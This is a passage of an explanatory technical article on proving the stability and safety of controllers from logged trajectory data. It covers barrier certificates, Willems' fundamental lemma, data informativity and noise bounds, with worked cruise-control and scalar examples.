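# Certifying AI Controller Safety from Trajectory Data When the Environment Model Is Unknown

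## What does it mean to certify a controller from trajectories?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. Thermostats and the neural networks that move robots' legs are both controllers. To certify a controller is to prove, before anyone relies on it, that the system it controls will settle where it should, or that the system will never enter a state marked as dangerous. Control theorists have traditionally started such proofs from a mathematical model of the system, often a set of equations from physics. Many systems have no such model, or have one that is too crude to trust or too complicated to use. Engineers may still have a log of what the system did, and many researchers have recently studied how much they can prove from such a log.

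A car that keeps its distance makes a convenient example. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it behind traffic, and Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, give a version with all its numbers. The *state*, the set of quantities that determines what happens next, is the car's speed v and the gap d to the car in front. The *input* u is the force at the wheels, positive for driving and negative for braking, up to 10,000 newtons either way. Time runs in steps of a tenth of a second, and one step changes the state as follows:

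v⁺ = v + (0.1/1650) · (u − R(v))

d⁺ = d + 0.1 · (v_front − v)

The plus sign marks the value one step later, 1650 is the car's mass in kilograms, and R(v) = 125 + 1.2v + 0.55v² is the resistance from the road and air. The front car drives at 22 metres per second. Liu and colleagues add disturbances for wind and for changes in the front car's speed, which the arithmetic below leaves out.

Any system of this kind has the form x⁺ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input and x⁺ is the next state. A controller π maps the state to an input, u = π(x), and the system and controller together form the *closed loop*, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). A *trajectory* is a time-ordered record of states and inputs. It can be split into transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state.

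### Proofs for a known system

Stability concerns an equilibrium, a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions: an equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The standard proof, due to Lyapunov, avoids solving the system's equations by using a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it, like an energy. The equilibrium is stable if V never rises from one step to the next, and asymptotically stable if V falls at every state except the equilibrium, by an amount that grows with distance from it.

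Suppose the cruise controller cancels the resistance R(v) exactly and adds 1650 newtons of correction for every metre per second of speed error e. As long as the force stays within its limits, the error at the next step is e⁺ = 0.9e. Then V = e² falls to 81% of its previous value at each step, so V is a Lyapunov function and the speed converges to its target.

That proof does not rule out a collision, because a car that settles perfectly at 30 metres per second will run into a car ahead doing 22. *Safety* is the separate property that no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters the unsafe set. In the example, the rule is d ≥ 1.8v, a headway of 1.8 seconds.

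Obeying the rule now does not guarantee obeying it later. For example, at a speed of 40 the rule requires a gap of 72 metres, so a gap of 72.5 metres is allowed. After one step of full braking, the speed is about 39.3 and the gap is 70.7 metres, but the rule now requires 70.8. No permitted input could have prevented this violation. Proving safety therefore involves finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the closed loop is safe.

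A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that supplies such a set. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, state the conditions for discrete time. For a fixed controller π and two numbers η < γ they come to this:

- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state
- B(x) ≥ γ at every unsafe state
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ B(x) at every state

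B starts at η or below and no step raises it, so it never reaches γ and the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. A weaker version lets B rise by up to c per step, but guarantees safety only for fewer than (γ − η)/c steps. With η = 0, γ = 1 and c = 0.001, that is fewer than 1,000 steps, or just under 100 seconds of driving. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a B does not show that the controller is unsafe.

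Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. A *control barrier function* is positive inside the safe set, and at every state some input must keep its next value at or above a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of its present one. Liu and colleagues use B = d − 1.8v − 0.5 for the car. At a speed of 30 metres per second and a gap of 60 metres, B is 5.5. Holding that speed lowers B by 0.8 per step and takes it below zero on the seventh, whereas full braking raises it by about 0.36. Full braking stops being a remedy at some speed above 33 metres per second, so a barrier function must be given with the range of states on which its condition holds. A safety filter checks this condition online, passing the controller's input through if the condition holds and otherwise substituting the nearest input that satisfies it. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a predictive controller with a target speed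 of 30 broke the distance rule behind the slower car without a filter but obeyed it with one.

### Where the proof breaks

Two of the three barrier conditions involve only B and the sets the engineer has specified. The third contains f, and so does the Lyapunov condition, which compares V now with V one step later. When f is unknown, nobody can check either of these last two conditions over the whole state space.

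If the log records the car going from x to x⁺ under the controller, we can check whether B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) by computing both values, without knowing the equation for the car's motion. But the proof requires this inequality to hold at every state, and any log contains only finitely many.

The log does not determine how the car behaves at states that were not recorded. Suppose it contains a million transitions, but none with a speed within 0.01 m/s of 27.3 m/s. One car fits every transition, and a second is identical except that it lurches forward within that range of speeds. The second car's f is the first car's f plus a bump that is zero at every recorded point and can be smooth everywhere. Both cars produce the same log, so any procedure that uses only the log must return the same verdict on both. If a trajectory passes through that range and the lurch is large enough, a verdict of "safe" is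 false for the second car.

In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a fixed sequence of actions, such as the short bursts of commands that some robot policies emit. They add a bump of height a to one system and subtract it from another, at a point that the plan visits but the data do not cover. The next states then differ by 2a, and a can be any number. A certifier that must be right about every system consistent with the data therefore has to decline, return an infinitely wide range of possible states, or assume something about the system away from the data. Huang and colleagues call this a trilemma because a certifier cannot be sound, return a finite range and assume nothing about the unseen region all at once. Limiting the bump's height and steepness makes a finite range possible, but its width stays above zero, and the dynamics can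 amplify the remaining difference over the rest of the plan.

More data narrow the gaps but do not close them, unless the system is noise-free and has finitely many states and inputs, so that someone could try every combination.

No method can learn from data without prior assumptions, a limit learning theorists know as the No-Free-Lunch theorem. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, cite the theorem before listing what their method for safe exploration requires: one control already known to be safe, a way to reset the system, and smooth dynamics. They describe these assumptions as mild. But their safety guarantee also needs a numerical bound on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities can be, because a smooth function can still have an arbitrarily tall bump. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification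 for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, judge strong guarantees over many steps generally infeasible without prior constants such as a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change between nearby points. They therefore make a weaker claim, certifying safety one step at a time.

Every guarantee from trajectories is thus a conditional statement: if the assumption holds, these data prove that property.

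### By way of a model, or without one

There are two ways to get a certificate from a log. *Indirect* methods identify a model from the data and then verify the controller on that model. For the car, an engineer might know the form of the equations, estimate the air-drag coefficient and the front car's speed, and check the barrier condition for every value consistent with the estimates. Liu and colleagues' controller works much like this, starting from ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 for the drag coefficient and 20 to 32 for the front car's speed.

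*Direct* methods do not build a model. One common approach is to write B as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as powers of v and d, with unknown weights. Each transition gives one linear inequality in the weights, B(x⁺) ≤ B(x), and an optimiser searches for weights that satisfy all of these inequalities and the conditions on the starting and unsafe states.

The argument for the direct route rests mostly on the difficulties of identification. A proof about a model carries over to the real system only with a bound on the difference between them, and Samari and colleagues regard that difference as hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. Identification can also be the harder problem. Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, study systems that switch between several linear rules. Identifying such systems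 is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. However, the direct route still establishes the inequalities only at the recorded transitions, and extending them to other transitions requires a further argument.

### Three ways to deal with the unseen states

Samari and colleagues sort the guarantees into three families according to what does the carrying.

*Statistical* guarantees require independent samples from one fixed distribution, which in practice usually means many separate runs, but they don't require knowing the form of f. With a chosen confidence, the certificate's conditions fail on at most a chosen small fraction of states. The guarantee takes this probabilistic form even when the system is deterministic.

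*Smoothness-based* guarantees need a valid Lipschitz constant and samples dense enough to cover the whole space of states and inputs. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of that space. For a deterministic system sampled on a grid, these methods guarantee that the conditions hold at every state. If the samples are random, the guarantee holds only with a certain level of confidence.

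*Structural* guarantees often need only a single trajectory varied enough to pass a rank condition, and the knowledge that the system belongs to a class such as linear or polynomial systems. For a deterministic system with noise-free or bounded-noise data, the guarantee again covers every state and is not probabilistic, as long as the system is in the class.

The claims differ because each approach deals with the bump differently. Statistical methods allow the bump but limit how much of the state space it can affect. A Lipschitz constant limits its slope, so it cannot rise far between two close samples. A linear system cannot have such a bump, because a linear function that is zero in enough independent directions is zero everywhere.

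The statistical and smoothness-based methods require restarting the system many times from prescribed or random states, and Samari and colleagues consider them mainly suited to simulators. This is a limitation because a proof from a simulator's transitions applies only to the simulator. An engineer can collect a single run from the machine itself, but the proof then depends entirely on having assumed the right class of system.

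### Two meanings of "with high probability"

Probability enters these guarantees in two ways, and Samari and colleagues separate them at the outset. Some systems are random, so that the same state and input can lead to different next states. Quite apart from that, the data may be a random sample, and an unlucky sample can support a false conclusion. Wu and colleagues' guarantee contains both, plus a fraction of states in between:

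P_data [ accept ⇒ P_x [ P_w [ f(x, w) ∈ S ] ≥ 1 − α₂ ] ≥ 1 − α₁ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here S is the safe set, w is the random disturbance, and f already includes the controller. With α₂ = 0.01, a state is good if the system, starting there, stays in S for one more step with probability at least 99%. With α₁ = 0.05, the certified claim is that at least 95% of the states in S are good. With δ = 0.000001, the chance of drawing data that lead the procedure to accept when that claim is false is at most one in a million.

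The innermost number describes randomness in the system itself, such as the gust of wind. It compounds over time. If every state along the way is a good one, a 99% guarantee per step ensures only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, which is ten seconds for the car. Brogat-Motte and colleagues define safety using the same kind of randomness. They take the probability of being in the safe region at each instant of a run and use the lowest value. A high value is a weaker guarantee than a high probability of staying safe throughout the run.

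The middle number measures volume, but a closed-loop system may spend more time in some parts of that volume than in others. Kenanian and colleagues warn against reading "most states" as "most trajectories". In their example, each step multiplies one coordinate by 0.14 and the other by 1.35, so every trajectory diverges unless the growing coordinate starts at exactly zero. An energy-like function can still decrease over much of the space, and the region where it increases becomes arbitrarily small as the growth factor approaches 1. With 1.01 in place of 1.35, the squared distance from the origin decreases in about 91% of directions, yet almost every trajectory still diverges.

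The outermost number, δ, accounts for randomness in the sampled data. It limits how often the procedure would accept a false claim if someone repeated it with fresh data, which is different from the chance that a particular certificate that has already been issued is wrong. More data can support a smaller δ or a smaller α₁, but it doesn't change how the wind affects the car. If gusts push the car out of the safe set too often, it needs a better controller.

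## When does one experiment reveal a linear system?

An engineer can prove more from a log about linear systems than about any other class of systems. The next state of a linear system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where the current state x consists of n numbers, the input u consists of m numbers, and A and B are fixed matrices. An engineer who knows only that the system has this form still has to find the n(n + m) entries of A and B. If the sensors measure the whole state without noise, each transition gives n equations for these entries.

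The smallest case, x⁺ = ax + bu, has one state and one input. Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so the state grows by 20% per step without input. The engineer, who does not know these values, applies the inputs 0 and −1 from a starting state of 1 and records the states 1, 1.2 and 0.44. The transition from 1 to 1.2 gives a = 1.2. The next one gives 1.2a − b = 0.44, so b = 1. These two transitions determine how the system behaves at every state and under every input, including states a million times larger than any in the log. This extrapolation depends entirely on the assumption that the system is linear, and no real machine is linear over such a range.

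With more states and inputs, the engineer can arrange the log in three matrices, with one column for each of the T transitions:

X₀ = [x(0), x(1), …, x(T−1)]

U₀ = [u(0), u(1), …, u(T−1)]

X₊ = [x(1), x(2), …, x(T)]

A linear system fits the log if X₊ = AX₀ + BU₀. Exactly one system fits when X₀ stacked on U₀ has rank n + m, meaning the recorded pairs of state and input span the whole state-input space. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows that this *rank condition* is necessary and sufficient for identifying the system. In the example, the stacked matrix has rows (1, 1.2) and (0, −1), so its rank is 2.

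Reaching rank n + m requires at least n + m transitions, but that many transitions don't guarantee it. If the same system starts at 0 and receives the same inputs, its states are 0, 0 and −1. The first transition gives only 0 = 0 and the second gives b = 1, so a remains unknown. Someone planning an experiment on an unknown system would want an input that is guaranteed to produce rank n + m.

### Inputs that work from any start

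Jan Willems and colleagues supplied one in 2005, in a result that control theorists now call the *fundamental lemma*. It uses a measure of how varied an input is. The columns of the *Hankel matrix* of depth L, written H_L(u), are all the windows of L successive inputs in the record, starting with u(0) to u(L−1), then u(1) to u(L), and so on to the end. An input is *persistently exciting of order L* if this matrix has full row rank, mL.

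For a single input, this means that no fixed linear rule relates L successive values throughout the record. A constant input has only order 1, because each value equals the one before. A sine wave has order 2, because each value follows from the previous two. A random sequence almost always has the highest order that its length allows. The matrix has mL rows and T − L + 1 columns, so excitation of order L requires at least (m + 1)L − 1 samples.

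The lemma assumes a noise-free linear system that is *controllable*, meaning that suitable inputs can steer the state from any value to any other. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, two things follow:

- The states x(0), …, x(T−L), stacked on H_L(u), have full row rank n + mL, whatever the starting state.
- Every trajectory of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of length-L windows of the record, and every such sum is a possible trajectory.

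A single run therefore generates all the others. The starting state and the L inputs, which are n + mL numbers, determine a trajectory of length L. Full row rank means that, for any choice of these numbers, some weighted sum of the recorded windows matches them. By linearity, the same weights reproduce the rest of the trajectory.

It is less obvious why a condition on the input alone should say anything about the states. The scalar system shows the mechanism. Suppose the rank condition fails although the input has order 2. Then there are two numbers p and q, not both zero, with p·x(t) + q·u(t) = 0 at every recorded step. The relation also holds one step later, and substituting ax(t) + bu(t) for x(t+1) turns it into

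pa·x(t) + pb·u(t) + q·u(t+1) = 0.

Subtracting a times the original relation removes the state:

(pb − qa)·u(t) + q·u(t+1) = 0.

This is a fixed relation between successive inputs, which excitation of order 2 rules out unless both coefficients are zero. So q = 0, and therefore pb = 0. Controllability here means that b is not zero, so p = 0 as well, which contradicts the supposition. With n states, removing the state takes n such shifts, which is why the lemma requires n extra orders of excitation. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) gives the general proof along these lines.

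The failed experiment that started at 0 needs only one more input. The input sequence 0, −1, 0 has a depth-2 Hankel matrix with columns (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so the sequence has order 2. The states are then 0, 0, −1 and −1.2, and the last transition gives a = 1.2.

Setting L = 1 in the lemma gives the rank condition. It calls for excitation of order n + 1 and so for at least (m + 1)(n + 1) − 1 samples. Some examples:

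| System | States n | Inputs m | Fewest transitions that can meet the rank condition | Shortest input that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar example | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Car following at nearly constant speed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Small chemical reactor | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Larger machine | 12 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The car's time step is a tenth of a second, so five samples take half a second of driving. The sensors would also have to be perfect, and pumping the pedal in a regular sine wave would not reach the required order of 3.

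When the sensors measure the whole state, the engineer can compute the rank after the experiment and doesn't need to assume controllability or excitation. The lemma matters more when the sensors measure only an output, such as the gap without the speed. De Persis and Tesi (2019) point out in *Formulas for Data-driven Control* that the engineer can't check the rank directly if the states aren't recorded, but a sufficiently exciting input still ensures that the rank condition holds.

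### How much of the lemma's conditions is necessary

A particular system may need less excitation than the lemma requires, since the two-transition log passed the rank condition with an input too short to have order 2. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) gives an example in which, at each step, the second state variable takes the value of the input and the first takes the previous value of the second. The three-sample input 1, 0, 0 then produces the states (p, q), (q, 1) and (1, 0), and the stacked matrix has full rank for every p and q, although the lemma would require five samples.

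But this works because of the particular system, which the engineer does not know beforehand. Shakouri and colleagues call an input *universal* if it reveals all trajectories of length L for every controllable system with n states, from every starting state. They prove that an input is universal only if it is persistently exciting of order n + L. For any less varied input, they construct a controllable system and a starting state for which it fails. Among single-input systems, almost every controllable one has some starting state from which a less varied input leaves the rank too low. The lemma's condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for an input fixed in advance to be universal. An experimenter who chooses each input after seeing the response to the last can use fewer samples, because the experiment only has to suit the system at hand.

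Rank is also a yes-or-no property. The input 0, −0.001, 0 passes the test and in exact arithmetic is as good as 0, −1, 0, but a sensor error of 0.001 would obscure it. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rank with a lower bound on the matrix H_L(u)H_L(u)ᵀ, which grows with the size and variety of the input. It then derives a lower bound on the richness of the resulting states. The input excites the state more in directions it moves easily than in directions it barely affects.

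Controllability can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the car in front returns to its cruising speed after any disturbance, at a rate that depends on its driver. The force at the following car's wheels does not affect the front car's speed. If the front car holds its speed throughout the log, the data cannot reveal that rate, however much excitation the following car receives, and so cannot support a certificate that depends on it.

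*On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (Yu, Talebi and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with enough excitation, the log still generates every trajectory whose starting state is a sum of three parts: a state that the inputs can reach from zero, a state in the smallest subspace that contains the log's starting state and that A maps into itself, and a state that does not affect the outputs. In the example, a log that began while the front car was recovering from a disturbance would contain the missing rate.

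Predictive control can therefore do without controllability if its data come from the run in progress. In data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC, the controller replaces the model with a weighted sum of recorded windows. At each step it chooses the weights so that the sum matches the latest measurements and continues into the best permitted future under the control objective. *Feasibility certificates for DeePC* (2026) still treats the lemma as the basis of such controllers. Yu and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to predictive control with the true model, even for an uncontrollable system, provided that the recorded windows belong to the same run, because the record then already contains any motion that the inputs cannot influence. They simulated a system with four states, two of which the input could not affect. After 25 samples of small random inputs, the output that the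 input could influence followed its target. The equivalence may fail if the windows come from a different run.

Yu and colleagues also lower the required excitation from n + L to δ + L, where δ is the degree of the minimal polynomial of A, the shortest polynomial that gives zero when evaluated at A. The proof above takes δ shifts to remove the state. When A is unknown, there is usually no reason to assume that δ is less than n, but a group of identical machines is an exception. Ten identical vehicles with four states and two inputs each form a system with n = 40 and m = 20, for which the lemma requires at least 860 samples. Because δ is at most 4 for the whole group, the minimum falls to 104.

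For other settings the theory is less complete. Borghesi (2025), in *Learning and optimal control of uncertain systems via data-driven methods*, knew of no unified account of how to use a system's input to impose excitation on its trajectories, only of sufficient conditions for particular frameworks. Continuous-time systems are also difficult because their equations of motion involve the derivative of the state, which sensors rarely measure. *Data-driven representation of continuous-time linear time-invariant behaviors via Hankel integral operators* (2026) gives a continuous-time version of the lemma whose excitation condition applies only to the input, which need not be differentiable.

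### From the log to a controller

Knowing that the log determines the system, an engineer could compute A and B and design a controller in the usual way. De Persis and Tesi found a formula that goes from the log to the closed loop directly. Let the controller be linear, u = Kx, so that the closed loop is x⁺ = (A + BK)x. If the rank condition holds, then for any K there is a matrix G, with T rows and n columns, such that

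X₀G = I and U₀G = K,

where I is the identity matrix. It follows that

A + BK = AX₀G + BU₀G = (AX₀ + BU₀)G = X₊G.

The closed loop is therefore x⁺ = X₊Gx, and the right-hand side contains only recorded states and the matrix G.

In the scalar example, let the candidate controller be K = −1. The two entries of G satisfy g₁ + 1.2g₂ = 1 and −g₂ = −1, so g₂ = 1 and g₁ = −0.2. Then X₊G = 1.2 · (−0.2) + 0.44 · 1 = 0.2. The engineer has thus verified, without running the controller, that it shrinks the state to a fifth of its value at every step, which agrees with 1.2 − 1.

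To find a controller, one treats G as the unknown. A linear closed loop is stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀP⁻¹x for some positive definite matrix P, and V falls at every step if P − (X₊G)P(X₊G)ᵀ is positive definite. This inequality multiplies the unknowns G and P together, which makes it hard to solve. De Persis and Tesi substitute Q = GP. Since X₀G = I, this gives P = X₀Q, and the condition becomes the requirement that X₀Q is symmetric and that the block matrix

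[ X₀Q  X₊Q ]

[ (X₊Q)ᵀ  X₀Q ]

is positive definite. The unknown Q now enters only linearly. Such a condition is a *linear matrix inequality*, and standard software solves it efficiently. Any solution gives a stabilising gain K = U₀Q(X₀Q)⁻¹, and every stabilising gain comes from some solution. In the scalar example Q = (−0.2, 1) gives a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, which is positive definite, and the gain is −1. The full set of solutions yields every gain between −2.2 and −0.2.

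The same V is also a barrier certificate if one of its levels separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

De Persis and Tesi tried the method in simulation on a chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs, which is unstable without control. They applied 15 random values to each input at intervals of 0.1 seconds, one more than the minimum of 14. From this second and a half of data the solver returned the gain

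K = [0.761, −1.136, 1.695, −1.812; 3.535, 0.483, 3.301, −2.622],

with a semicolon between its two rows, and this gain stabilised the reactor. They also used 15 samples to compute the gain that minimises a quadratic cost on states and inputs. It differed from the gain that a standard solver computed from the true A and B by about one part in ten million.

That agreement is expected. De Persis and Tesi also derive a formula for the system without a controller, in which A and B equal X₊ times a right inverse of the stacked data matrix. This is the ordinary least-squares estimate of a linear model, and they describe it as "a covert system identification result". The closed-loop formula does not include A and B explicitly, but it depends on the rank condition, and whenever that condition holds, A and B can be computed from the same log. The computation can fairly be called model-free, but the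 method still assumes that the system is linear, that A and B do not change, and that the recorded state is complete.

A short log may not show that a system is nonlinear, because any n + m transitions that meet the rank condition fit some linear system perfectly. For example, adding the term 5(x − 1)(x − 1.2) to the scalar system changes neither the log nor the certificate for K = −1, since the term is zero at 1 and at 1.2. But from a state of 0, the real closed loop now goes to 6 and then to 121.2.

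### When the log fits many systems

Most existing logs come from plants that were already running under a controller. Suppose the scalar system operates under u = −0.5x. Its states are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, and every transition gives the same equation, a − 0.5b = 0.7. Feedback has removed the excitation because U₀ is always −0.5 times X₀, so the stacked matrix keeps rank 1 however long the log is. The true system, a = 1.2 and b = 1, satisfies the equation, but so does a = 0.2 and b = −1, where the input pushes the state in the opposite direction.

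The ambiguity is harmless for the controller already in use. Under K = −0.5 the closed loop is a − 0.5b, so every system consistent with the log obeys x⁺ = 0.7x, and the engineer can certify that gain without knowing a or b. The gain K = −1 would do better on the true system, with a closed loop of 0.2. But the log is also consistent with the system a = 0.2, b = −1, on which K = −1 gives x⁺ = 1.2x and the state diverges, so the log alone is not enough to certify K = −1. For the systems consistent with the log, the closed loop under K = −1 is 0.7 − 0.5b, which is stable for b between −0.6 and 3.4, so an engineer who also knew from the physics that b lies between 0 and 3 could certify this gain.

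Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues built a general theory on this observation. They consider all systems in the assumed class that could have produced the data, and call the data *informative* for a goal if a single controller achieves the goal on every such system. For stabilisation of a linear system, they prove that data are informative if and only if X₀ has rank n and some matrix G satisfies X₀G = I and makes X₊G stable. The gain is K = U₀G, as in De Persis and Tesi's formula, and can be computed from the same linear matrix inequality, but the inputs no longer have to be independent of the states.

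Their example is an unstable system with two states and one input, where A = [1.5, 0; 1, 0.5] and B = [1; 0]. The log contains the states (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, 1), with an input of −1 at both steps. The rank condition requires at least three transitions here, so these two cannot meet it, and a two-parameter family of systems fits the data. However, X₀ is invertible, and X₊ times its inverse is [0.5, −0.5; 1, 0.5], which is stable because its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.87. The gain K = [−1, −0.5] is the only one that stabilises every system in the family.

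In this example, as under K = −0.5 above, all the consistent systems have the same closed loop. Any gain that stabilizes all of them must have this effect. In the scalar case, the closed loop under a gain K is 0.7 + (0.5 + K)b, where b can be any number, so the closed loop can be arbitrarily large unless K is exactly −0.5. With several states the argument takes more care, because a matrix can grow without its eigenvalues growing, but van Waarde, Eising and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

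So informative data may not determine A and B, but they do determine A + BK exactly. They can leave open only how the system would respond to inputs that the certified controller never applies. Under this theory, data can prove the stability of a system with no input, or with a fixed controller, only if they identify its dynamics uniquely.

Even if every system consistent with the data has a stabilising gain, there may be no single gain that stabilises them all. The run from a starting state of 0, with inputs 0 and −1, showed that b = 1 but left a unknown. If a is 1, the gain must lie between −2 and 0, and if a is −1, it must lie between 0 and 2. Since nobody can tell from the log which system is the real one, the data are not informative for stabilisation.

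The amount of information needed depends on the goal. To prove a gain optimal for a quadratic cost, the data must essentially identify the system, because the proof compares the gain with alternatives whose results must also be known. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) treats the question of whether data are informative for the goal as more basic than the choice between direct and indirect methods, because both need such data. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Sasahara, 2025) extends the question to inexact data.

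### Exciting an unstable or dangerous system

The most informative experiments excite a system in every direction, which many systems do not tolerate. A state that grows by 20% per step grows about thirteenfold in the 14 steps that the reactor's dimensions require, and by a factor of more than 100,000 in the 64 steps required for twelve states and four inputs. De Persis and Tesi note that the minimum length at least lets an engineer calculate beforehand how long the system must run without control. They consider this practical for systems of moderate size that are not strongly unstable.

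One remedy is to restart the system and combine several short runs. The 2020 paper by van Waarde and colleagues extends the fundamental lemma to such runs, provided that their Hankel matrices, placed side by side, have full row rank. No run has to be exciting enough by itself. With four states and two inputs, two runs of nine samples or ten runs of five can replace the single run of 14. This raises the total from 14 samples to 18 or 50, but a state that grows by 20% per step reaches only about 2.5 times its initial size in five steps. The result also applies to records with missing samples. In one of the paper's examples, a 20-sample log with gaps splits into three usable pieces, which together are enough to identify a two-state system.

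If a stabilising controller already exists, the engineer can leave it running and add an exciting signal r to its output, so that u = Kx + r. With r as the input, the system is x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Br, which is controllable whenever the original is, so the lemma applies. In the scalar example with the controller u = −0.5x, adding 0.1 to the input once, when the state is 1, gives inputs of −0.4 and −0.4 and states of 1, 0.8 and 0.56. The two equations a − 0.4b = 0.8 and 0.8a − 0.4b = 0.56 then give a = 1.2 and b = 1. Without the added signal, the data could not determine a and b, however long the controller ran. The method requires a controller that already stabilises the unknown system, so it is better suited to improving a controller than to finding the first one.

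Remaining stable is also a weaker requirement than staying inside a safe region during the experiment. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, study how to choose starting states so that every system still consistent with the data stays inside the region. Safe learning is impossible without prior knowledge. For example, take the system x⁺ = ax with the safe region from −1 to 1. If a could be any number, 0 is the only safe starting state, and starting there reveals nothing about a. If the engineer knows that a lies between −4 and 4, any start from −0.25 to 0.25 is safe for one step. One measurement from a nonzero start then gives a exactly. If a is 1.2, starts from −0.83 to 0.83 become safe for one step.

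Ahmadi and colleagues give a linear programming algorithm for systems with n states, where prior knowledge takes the form of linear inequalities on the entries of A. It either identifies the system from at most n safe one-step experiments or proves that no sequence of safe experiments can identify it. Identification generally takes n one-step experiments even without a safety requirement, so requiring safety does not increase the number. If the system must stay in the safe region forever after each start, a single trajectory is generally enough, but this result assumes that every candidate system is stable.

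Safety is easy to achieve here because a linear system's response scales in proportion to the push it receives. An experimenter can therefore start as close to zero as safety requires without losing information, as long as the sensors are perfect.

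## How can a guarantee survive noisy data?

Wind, uneven roads and everything else that the engineer does not measure add a disturbance w to a linear system, which becomes

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w.

When the data are noisy, methods that recover the system exactly from a log stop working. *From noisy data to feedback controllers* (van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi, 2020) gives an example with a log of three transitions from a system with one state and one input. The states are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the inputs are −½, ½ and −3/2. Without a disturbance, the first transition would require b = 0 and the second b = 2, so no system of the form x⁺ = ax + bu fits the log. If the disturbance w can take any value, every choice of a and b fits, because w can make up any difference. To learn anything from the log, the engineer needs a *noise bound*, an assumed limit on the size of the disturbances.

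If we skip this step and fit a and b by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared mismatches, we get a = 1.5 and b = 1. The true values are a = b = 1, and the disturbance was ½ at every step. The gain K = −2.2 gives a closed-loop coefficient of −0.7 on the fitted system but −1.2 on the true one, so a proof that covers only the fitted system would certify a controller that makes the state grow.

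The safer course extends the idea of informative data. The *consistent systems* are now all the systems that could have produced the log with disturbances within the noise bound. If the bound holds, the real system is one of them, so a controller that works on every consistent system also works on the real one.

### Two ways to limit the noise

Let W = [w(0), …, w(T−1)] collect the unknown disturbances. An *energy bound* limits them all together:

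WWᵀ = w(0)w(0)ᵀ + … + w(T−1)w(T−1)ᵀ ≤ Φ.

Here Φ is a known matrix, and the inequality means that Φ − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. With one state, this limits the sum of the squared disturbances. With several states and Φ = E·I, it limits that sum to E in every direction of the state space. A *per-sample bound* instead limits the length of the disturbance at every step, ‖w(t)‖² ≤ ε. Engineers often find this easier to justify, for example from the strongest gust they expect. It implies the energy bound with Φ = TεI.

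Nobody can see the disturbances in a log, but every candidate system implies a value for them, W = X₊ − AX₀ − BU₀. Substituting this into the energy bound gives

(X₊ − AX₀ − BU₀)(X₊ − AX₀ − BU₀)ᵀ ≤ Φ.

This is a *quadratic matrix inequality* in the unknown A and B, and its solutions are exactly the consistent systems. If the data meet the rank condition, the solutions form a bounded set, a kind of ellipsoid centred on the least-squares estimate. Otherwise the set is unbounded in the directions the experiment did not excite. The engineer may still be able to certify a gain, but only if every state-input pair it produces lies in the span of the recorded pairs.

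In the three-transition example, the implied disturbances are b/2, 1 − b/2 and 1.5b − a. Their true energy is 3 · 0.25 = 0.75. Suppose the engineer does not know this but assumes, correctly, that the energy is at most 1. The consistent systems then satisfy

b²/4 + (1 − b/2)² + (a − 1.5b)² ≤ 1,

which simplifies to

(a − 1.5b)² ≤ b − 0.5b².

The right-hand side is largest at b = 1, where it equals 0.5. With the gain K = −1.5, the closed loop is a − 1.5b, so on every system consistent with the data, each step multiplies the state by a factor of magnitude at most √0.5, just below 0.71. On the true system, the factor is −0.5. The proof does not require identifying a and b, and the engineer still does not know whether b is closer to 0.1 or to 1.9.

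A per-sample bound can be much more informative than an energy bound. If the engineer knows that no disturbance exceeds ½, the first transition gives b ≤ 1 and the second gives b ≥ 1, so b is exactly 1. The third transition puts a between 1 and 2, and every gain between −2 and −1 stabilises all of these systems. The same knowledge implies an energy bound of 0.75, which leaves b anywhere from 0.29 to 1.71 and guarantees stability only for gains between −1.92 and −1.08.

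Both bounds cover disturbances that act on the system, and assume the sensors measure the state exactly. Sensor errors are harder to handle because the mismatch they cause depends on the unknown A. If the recorded state is off by v(t), the mismatch in a transition is v(t+1) − Av(t).

### When one inequality implies another

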